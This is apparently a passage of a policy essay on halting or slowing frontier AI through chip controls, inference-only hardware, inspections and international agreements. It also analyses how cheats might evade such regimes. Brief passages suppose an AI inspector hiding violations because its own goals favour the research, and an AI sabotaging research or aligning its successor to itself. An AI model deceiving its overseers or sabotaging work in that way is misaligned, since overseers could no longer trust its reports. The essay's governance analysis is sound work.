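The stock of chips is large compared with the number used in the biggest training runs. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A cluster of that size could do two or three such runs a year.

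Amazon's cluster for Anthropic has about 500,000 chips, but each is much weaker than the newest ones. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators*, each does 667 trillion calculations a second, against 2,307 trillion for Google's Ironwood chip, so the whole cluster does about as much arithmetic as 145,000 Ironwoods. If Astra's chips were comparable to Ironwood, this site could train one such model at a time. If the world had 20 million comparable chips (an illustrative figure), it could train 200 at once.

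Existing chips wear out. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that technical analyses put their useful life at one to three years, citing among others an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. If that is right, halting production would remove most of the world's training capacity within about three years. But chip owners usually assume a longer life in their accounts, and someone saving chips for a secret project could make them last longer by leaving them switched off.

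As a stopgap, governments could limit what companies do with their chips. Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder measure. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would shift chips away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company begins with 64 per cent of its compute on such research and 19 per cent on serving customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a takeover and should be used to arrange something more durable.

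### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and ASML has never sold China an EUV machine. These controls are the closest thing to a test of the chokepoints. They have kept China short of compute. Fithian says the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI.

The restrictions have also leaked badly. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, stockpiled chip components and high-bandwidth memory before the rules took effect. TSMC produced more than three million advanced chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Chinese companies, sometimes in breach of the rules. DeepSeek trained strong models partly on American chips that it had bought legally because the restrictions came late. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets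 and that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Any stricter plan would have to deal with front companies, since they allegedly obtained chips even from the company that controlled the chokepoint.

A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require exported chips to carry security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another mechanism, which limits how many chips an owner can link together. This would help against smuggling, because a smuggled chip could be sold but not made part of a large cluster.

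American policy has moved toward selling more chips. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped a Biden administration rule that limited sales to companies based in countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. Each such company could have bought only 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in 2027. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* says the limit was meant to keep these countries at least a year behind the frontier. If each chip that trained Astra does the work of four H100s, a company at the limit could not have matched that training run on the same schedule.

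By February 2026 a new policy allowed China to buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get almost a million of them. That figure is an upper limit on purchases, not a count of sales, but it was more than twice the number of comparable chips China's own factories were expected to make that year. On the same four-to-one assumption, a million H200s could support two runs of Astra's size at once.

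The US government has not moved toward a halt since then. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that Amodei, who had proposed one, conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. In November, *Nautilus* reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

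China has responded by building a great deal of cheap power, scaling up its own AI chips, and relying on open models that need less compute, according to *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory. Its weak point is still lithography. Fithian says Chinese firms can build the second-best type of lithography machine but need parts from overseas. Factories can make fairly advanced chips on such machines by exposing one layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

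Export controls target China while American developers keep advancing, so Chinese developers can still learn from the American leaders. A halt on all developers would end that learning, because there would be no new advances to copy.

### Chips that cannot train

Fithian proposed such a halt with the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and two dozen other researchers in an October 2026 working paper. They call it a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train much stronger systems for perhaps ten years.

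During inference, a question goes through the network and an answer comes out, without changing the parameters. Training runs the same calculation, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. It also has to combine the results from every chip before it can take the next step. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that this is why training a very large model takes tens of thousands of GPUs that communicate as one system.

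Holliday told *Nautilus* that an inference-only chip restricts operations that training needs and specialises in those that inference needs. The backward calculation is hard to leave out because it consists largely of the same multiplications as inference. Designers could more easily make the parameters impossible to change, or leave out the memory and fast links that large-scale training depends on.

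The most extreme version already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a card from the Toronto startup Taalas with one small Meta model permanently encoded in its transistors. The card needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, and Taalas claims it runs the model 74 times as fast as an H200, though nobody had published independent tests. Nobody can retrain the encoded model. The card has some rewritable memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behavior, but somebody would have to train those add-ons on other chips.

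Cards with an AI model built into the silicon have had little commercial appeal so far, because a better model soon comes out. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause in AI development would remove this drawback.

A chip that can run more than one model would need a lock that accepts only approved models. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) shows how a related lock could work. Each block of the chip generates a fresh random number, and an authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and stops working without a valid licence. In the paper's example, each block needs two licences a day. An owner could not reuse an old licence, because the chance of the same number coming up again is negligible. Engineers can build this lock into future chips, but they could add it to existing chips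 only in software, which is easier to tamper with.

*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) presents inference-only chips as the answer to the fear that an adversary would keep developing AI in secret. Krueger, who co-wrote the working paper, says nobody could use such a chip to advance the AI frontier, even after stealing it or smuggling it abroad.

A pause in training might cost the industry only a modest amount at first, but a ten-year ban on Nvidia's main products would be much more disruptive. When chip shares fell in September on talk of such a pause, analysts told the Los Angeles Times that current models could keep serving customers, and one expected no material slowdown in growth (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also warn that companies whose models are already approved could become privileged monopolists.

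### Finding the old chips

Factories would need time to produce the new chips, so the plan also has to cover existing ones. Governments would register them, check that nobody uses them for training, and phase them out as replacements arrive. Scientists might keep some in internationally governed "preserves" for research that they declare and conduct openly.

Krueger says that governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian explains that chips are expensive equipment that leaves records when it is made, sold and reported for tax. A company that hid $10 million worth of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

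This argument works well for ordinary businesses but less well for the owners who matter most. A government that wanted a secret reserve would not need the deduction, and Huawei's alleged use of front companies shows that purchase records can identify the wrong buyer. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay in favour of stopping chip production, argues that data centres are easy to hide while chip factories are hard to hide. That supports the production ban but casts doubt on the census.

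Inspectors would also have to tell inference from training on the chips they had found. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out what its author would need to see before trusting such checks to slow training substantially. At least one of these would have to be in place:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of a chip's calculations or memory, which leaves too little for secret training
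- memory wipes every few minutes, which would destroy a half-trained model
- repeat runs of the model's answers, strict enough that almost no hidden data could leave the building inside them

The author knew of nobody who had built a prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian accepts that the tools need more time. He argues that they don't have to be perfect, because a cheater would have to divert 100,000 chips for months and pretend that the chips were being used for something else.

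The remaining limit, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is that inspectors can check only the chips they monitor, so they cannot rule out progress in secret data centres.

### Why ten years

Whether the pause could last a decade depends on how many chips escape the census and, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say, on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose again that the world holds 20 million training chips, and that a cheat wants to train a system needing ten times Astra's compute, or a million chips running for about five months. The table shows how long the cheat would have to wait before better algorithms made that possible with its hidden chips.

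| Yearly fall in compute needed | 0.1% hidden (20,000 chips) | 1% hidden (200,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 9.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 3× | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16× | 1.4 years | 7 months |

A ten-year pause therefore requires both the 99.9 per cent census and progress in algorithms at about half the threefold rate that is the lowest estimate for recent years. Slower progress is plausible, because researchers test new methods by training models and would have far fewer chips for that. But AI agents running on inference-only chips could look for better methods. A cheat who trained for two years instead of five months would also need only about a fifth as many chips. With these figures, three or four years looks like a more cautious estimate than ten, and it falls quickly if the census misses one chip in a hundred.

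The estimate also depends on how advanced AI is when the pause begins. *AI Breakout Time* argues that existing models speed up the building of their successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it. If the pause starts later, a developer who breaks it therefore has less work left to do and better AI to help with it.

### Ways around a ban on training

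Spreading the work over many sites would make it harder to see. Suppose 100 secret sites held 1,000 chips each, and each chip drew about 500 watts, roughly what Amazon's chips draw. Each site would then use half a megawatt before cooling, compared with 50 megawatts for a single site holding all the chips. Satellites would probably miss the small sites.

A cheat who spreads training across many sites has to share results between them. Sharing the results for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about 27 minutes over a line that carries ten gigabits a second, so sharing after every step is impractical if a step takes ten seconds. Newer methods let each site take many steps alone and then merge the results. Merging after every 1,000 steps would add only about a sixth to the training time, though sites that work apart for so long may learn less from each step. Distributed training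 could therefore evade a search for large buildings. It would not help the cheat acquire 100,000 chips without leaving a record, so the census becomes more important.

A more serious gap is that inference can make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference, so a developer who cheats might run them on permitted hardware and use a small hidden cluster only to adjust the parameters. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of the shift toward inference depend on whether developers use it in products or for training inside the laboratory. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticizes export controls for targeting the first stage of training while inference was becoming central to progress. Even without more training, people can often get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem.

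An approved-models rule would help if the approved models refused to assist with banned research. Governments could also scan requests to the models to catch such research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* finds that inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to cover nearly every cluster to be confident of catching it. The ban on training chips is therefore strong against someone building a much larger model from scratch but weaker against someone improving an existing one.

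### After the halt

An ordinary pause, which stops training but not chip production, could end badly, because chips would pile up and developers could use them all at once afterward. Researchers call this a compute overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which compute keeps growing. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to a running total of risk while it lasts, because the paused model is not very dangerous, and avoids 0.201 later. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises total risk, because developers spend the year holding a more dangerous model. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises faster than that, catching up quickly after the pause could cancel the benefit.

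The hardwired pause mostly avoids an overhang, since the chips that accumulate are useless for training and the old ones disappear. But the halt is reversible, because the factories remain and TSMC could make training chips again on the same machines once someone supplied the design. A government that left the arrangement would need time to make enough chips and then months to train on them, and others would probably notice in that time.

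Somebody also has to impose the halt. Holliday and Fithian assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused too. Fithian thinks governments could slow an unwilling superpower a lot, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. Voters may be moving faster than governments. In the American elections of November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures concerning data centres went against the industry, though a local ban on data centres does not restrict chips elsewhere.

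This changes what premise 5 can claim. Governments can find out who makes advanced chips without an AI, and a few of them acting together could cut off the supply. That could prevent most new projects far beyond today's frontier for several years and make the rest easier to notice. Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot stop rivals now is too strong if it means that governments lack the ability, but it has held so far as a prediction about what they will choose to do.

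A chip halt lasting several years is a borderline pivotal act because it doesn't provide permanent safety. Destroying every chip factory is borderline for the same reason, since people would eventually rebuild them. A negotiated halt is better in one respect, because the factories would stay open under inspection and nobody would have a grievance that motivated rebuilding. It would still count as pivotal only if people used the time to solve alignment or to arrange a lasting limit on who may build dangerous AI. A halt also gets harder the later it starts, because each year of unrestricted production adds chips that inspectors would have to find. If they missed one chip in a thousand, a larger stock would leave enough for a larger secret cluster.

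## Agreements to stop or slow AI development

A few governments could cut off the supply of training chips, but they would first have to agree to. Critch argued in 2022 that any change that drastic should come from a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each contribute a part, rather than from one actor's pivotal act.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system". People would make the whole internet far more secure, including satellites and household devices, and install a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Some institutions might design and build the emitters, and others would install them in their own territory. Critch asked readers to assume this would be enough protection, because his point was about who does it. He thought sharing the work among institutions was safer, because the changes would come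 piece by piece, and easier, because it would avoid the alarm that a plan to act alone creates. He did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could break in, even through hardware flaws. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence they would use against a country that refused monitoring. He thought a plan could easily sound less scary if it was vague, so he had made his own example blunt.

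He is right that the immune system needs surveillance and force. But it would not necessarily need the world dictatorship he assumed in his questions, since each state could run the emitters on its own territory, as it runs its own police. The difficulty is that if a state refuses, the others must either compel it or leave a gap. The parties to an AI treaty face the same choice.

Bensinger added that extra steps and actors make a plan's flaws harder to spot. Kulveit thought the stricter vocabulary ruled out useful ideas too early. One of his examples was a process with an 80 per cent chance each year of getting 20 per cent of developers to take safety seriously. If that means 20 per cent of those not yet convinced, the process would convince about 58 per cent of them in five years on average. That is a large change, but the remaining 42 per cent could still build a lethal system, so the process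 also needs rules for developers it has not persuaded.

### What the drafts would forbid

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress toward superintelligence while leaving people free to use today's AI. Its members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (single multiplications or additions) and monitor runs above 10²². They would also register and monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

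An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full efficiency would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. An owner just below the registration limit could therefore do little harm alone. The training limit is also low by current standards, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times as much.

But better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a fixed result falls threefold a year, then in a little over six years a run at the limit could match a system that now needs 10²⁷ operations. If it falls sixteenfold a year, that would take two and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. This is probably its most intrusive clause, because governments would forbid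 some kinds of thought and publication as well as some uses of machines.

An international technical body would check compliance. If a state or company inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware. The drafters think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

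The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published a plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. In it, the major powers agree before any of them regulates AI seriously at home. In August, Lifland and colleagues considered the opposite order, in which the United States first slows its own companies and then tries to extend the rules abroad. They think Washington could do this immediately, with almost no preparation, and they offer four options:

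- a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies publish
- a rule that companies may use a model to automate AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine
- a maximum level of risk, which licensed outside assessors would estimate for each company

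The second option leaves five per cent of a company's compute for everything else. A company that had been spending 64 per cent on making its models more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would have to cut that work about thirteenfold. Auditors with extensive access would check how the compute was divided. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from disguising capability work as safety work, because few would want to publish a discovery that helps their competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether each experiment counted as safety work.

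Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if governments could run it well, because it rewards whatever lowers risk. A company could switch to a less efficient but safer kind of AI without falling behind rivals that did the same. They admit that risk estimates are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them. Their example limit, under one per cent of existential risk a month, would allow each company about 11 per cent a year. If five companies each used their full allowance and the risks were independent, the total would be about 45 per cent a year.

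The third option now has the most competing versions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's November essay proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. To compare these waits, suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, the pace Anthropic reported.

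| Wait | Who proposed it | How much shorter the tasks of the models doing research would be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 8% |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for American law | 29% to 40% |
| 9 months | Lifland and colleagues | 79% |

A two-week delay hardly changes which AI does the research, but a nine-month delay would keep that AI more than two doublings behind. The longer delay would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues give for the rule.

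### How inspectors would check

An agreement between states that distrust each other needs a way to find out who is keeping it. The proposals differ in detail, but the work would go roughly in this order:

1. Governments count the chips, using factory, sales and tax records.
2. Owners move large clusters to declared sites, or open the existing sites to inspection.
3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, mainly to tell training from ordinary use.
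4. Inspectors look for banned research among the people and records of each company.
5. Members investigate anything suspicious and respond.

The first three steps rely on the chip census and the tests for hidden training, which are not yet reliable. The fourth needs less new technology. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors could work inside laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine equipment by hand, as they do at nuclear power plants and banks. They might also have AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, search its files for possible violations. AI Frontiers compares hiding a large training run from such inspectors to a plane taking off without the air-traffic controller noticing.

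That comparison is fair for declared sites, but there are ways around the checks. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, each small enough to escape registration, add up to 1,600 chips. Linked together at perfect efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, or in about ten weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. Linking them would be illegal under the draft, but inspectors would have to find the link. A government could also hide a whole site with the help of its intelligence service. Research is even harder to inspect, because a better training method may begin as a page of notes that a few people can test on a small number of chips.

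Inspections are also less reliable when they use the company's own AI, which would report nothing wrong if its owner had trained it to overlook certain files or if its own goals favored continuing the research. Using an outside AI reduces the first risk, but not necessarily the second.

Even willing companies have trouble giving outsiders full access. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Zvi called this an excellent commitment but reports that it has not fully held up in practice, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. A Chinese laboratory would presumably be no more willing to show its methods to American inspectors, or an American one to Chinese inspectors.

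### Why each party is tempted to cheat

Suppose two states have agreed to stop AI development. The invented scores below show how one of them might rank the outcomes, with 4 as the best.

| | The other state keeps the agreement | The other state breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| It breaks the agreement | 4 | 1 |

Each state gains a point by cheating, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, although both would have preferred to keep the agreement and score 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An essay on Lawfare explains why leaders might see AI this way. The winner could gain unassailable military dominance, while coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. The essay argues that the race is misguided, but a leader who sees AI this way will not stop first.

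Fear of losing control of AI changes the payoffs in the table. Suppose a state that races alone has a chance p of building a misaligned AI that ruins it, an outcome that scores 0. Cheating on a state that keeps its word is then worth 4 × (1 − p). If p exceeds 25 per cent, this is less than the 3 for keeping the agreement, so each state would rather keep it as long as the other does. Convincing evidence of danger therefore makes an agreement possible, but either state would still race if it expected the other to cheat.

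Inspection helps with the remaining distrust. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time for the other state to resume racing, which brings the cheat's score down to 1. Cheating is then worth

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d

This is less than 3 if the chance of detection, d, is above one third, even with no punishment and no fear of misalignment. If members also impose a sanction worth two points, a one-in-five chance of detection is enough. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter a calculating government, though they may not deter one that overestimates its ability to hide violations.

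Inspectors need time to find a secret training run. If they have a 10 per cent chance of spotting one in any month, they will catch a five-month run 41 per cent of the time and a two-month run only 19 per cent of the time. On the scores above, and without sanctions, only the shorter run would be worth the risk. An agreement therefore gets weaker as training runs get shorter, even if the monthly chance of detection stays the same.

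Companies face a similar problem. The staff who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's leaders cited the cost of pausing its strongest models in September as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

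The United States may not need China's agreement to begin slowing down. The newsletter mtslive raises this possibility in *America First*, since the need for global coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese developers rely on American models to keep up, as ChinaTalk and Lifland and colleagues think, an American slowdown would slow them too. But once they had closed the measured lead of about seven months, they would have to advance on their own, and nobody knows how fast they would go. A short domestic slowdown is therefore much less risky than a long one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented on the letter that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

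Some objections to stopping AI development are unrelated to cheating. Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. Inspections could address only the first of these reasons. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, he would oppose a pause even with perfect verification, and governments that share his view would have no reason to negotiate one.

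### Whether danger moves governments

Critch's process depends on outsiders responding to evidence. Wentworth doubted that they would, citing the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research. One reader of Critch's proposal suggested campaigning for such a ban as practice, arguing that campaigners would learn what works, or at least what fails, and that a clumsy attempt would not turn the AI industry or a political party against AI regulation. The reader also recalled, but was not sure, that leading biosecurity specialists thought there were easier ways to reduce the danger from engineered viruses.

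The United States did stop funding some of these experiments in 2014, but it resumed in 2017 and ordered new restrictions in May 2025. These measures limited only one country's funding. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Wentworth's, which is that alarming evidence tends to produce partial measures that governments can easily reverse. Most of what happened with AI in 2026 fits that description.

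On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. On 2 June 2026, he signed a new order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land (2026) described this as coming full circle in 17 months. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by O'Brien (2026), welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

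In the same month, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. This is the year's clearest evidence that a government can stop a leading company quickly without a new law. But it restricted who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. Legal scholars whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite regard such presidential interventions as less accountable and less stable than statutes.

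The July letter's signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research deliberately. They were not yet asking for a slowdown. More people signed afterward, and akrolsmir's later copy of the list has 1,386 names.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators inside companies, for democratic governments and industry to jointly control the pace of AI, and for coordination with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Later that month the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline may prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

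On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of it. The signatories said it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

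The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord also sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it, so all six could keep every promise and still race each other.

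In early December the administration and the companies set deadlines. According to Reuters, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date, which is a looser commitment. These milestones will show whether the signatories keep their promises, which is useful to know before relying on a larger one.

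### Company proposals and unfinished laws

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei explained that Anthropic would use its six-week delay in pretraining to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it past January if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the year's pace would fall only to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

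Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. The article takes this as a sign that the delay is real, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, but also that it was not a new concession. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since it exempts alignment and security work and Anthropic decides what counts.

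The essay mainly outlines legislation. Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, evaluators inside companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi agrees with much of this but doubts that the tests and reports would constrain companies much. He says Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy California law while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

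Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal within hours. They want the industry to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise the limit as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards suffice before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

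They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A low perplexity is hard to fake on text the model has never seen, but perplexity makes a poor legal threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning. InfoCom adds that the proposal does not settle who would enforce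 the limits or what role governments would play.

Legislators have stronger proposals to consider. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. California's government has recommended emergency powers to order a model shut down, continuous oversight by independent evaluators, and a cap on the compute that companies may devote to AI that does AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls these measures much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. He argues that the companies could not move their researchers out of the state within months, so a Californian law might bind them even if Congress did nothing. So far the plan is only a set of recommendations to the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

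| Step in 2026 | What it binds anyone to do | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Nothing, since the review is voluntary | No sanction |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Suspend access to its newest models, for some weeks | Federal law |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Nothing | Signatories' names |
| US–China hotline, September | Keep a channel open for reporting incidents | Diplomacy |
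| White House accord, September | Set up controls and audits in six companies | Reputation |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Start pretraining no earlier than January | Anthropic's own decision |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | Nothing | No sanction |
| Californian plan and Sanders–Casar bill | Nothing unless legislators pass them | Law, if they do |

Wentworth was too pessimistic if he meant that alarming demonstrations would not lead governments to act. An administration that had repealed AI rules brought some of them back, and it used export controls against a company it was otherwise encouraging to win the AI race. But so far he has been right about the measures that would matter most for stopping rivals. Nothing on the list prevents a company or a state from training a stronger model, except one company's promise about its own schedule, which it can revoke.

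China already has more of the regulation that an agreement to stop or slow AI development would need than the United States does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's rules, which include mandatory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. This shows that a government can examine every major model without crippling its industry, but also that examining models does not necessarily slow their development much.

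### What the time is for

Most of these proposals postpone the need for strong alignment but do not remove it. Altman and Brockman would raise their limits as safety improves, Amodei would let companies continue once they meet each threshold, and Lifland and colleagues would let the permitted level rise. MIRI's draft is stricter, but it also aims to prevent superintelligence from arriving before people are ready. Under any of them, somebody eventually builds a system that could kill everyone, and it must be aligned when they do. Until then, today's AI would be enough for most purposes because nobody would be allowed to build anything much stronger.

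The Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, wrote before the September summit that AI control lacks time more than it lacks chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could create more time. How much depends on how long an agreement lasts. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Whether that is enough depends on how long alignment takes. A permanent ban, such as Sanders and Casar propose, would remove the need for alignment, but only if the yearly chance of collapse kept falling toward zero even as training grew cheaper.

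A pause is also less useful if researchers can't use the time well. A strict halt leaves them only weak systems to study. A looser rule, such as the risk limit, would let them work with more capable AI when the case for its safety is good, but it would make the pause more dangerous. The better rule depends on how much researchers can learn about strong systems from weak ones, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about that.

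Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, and they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control. On their view, an agreement would still be necessary after researchers had solved alignment, because someone would have to enforce the limit on systems that obey their owners as well as on those that don't. In Yudkowsky's argument, a strong aligned AI is the means of stopping rivals, but if Altman and Brockman are right, an agreement has to limit that AI too.

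Weaker AI could help enforce an agreement by searching company records for banned research or comparing a data centre's power use with its declared work. This might raise the chance of catching a cheat from one in five to one in two. On the scores above, both sides would be tempted to break the agreement at the lower chance but not at the higher one.
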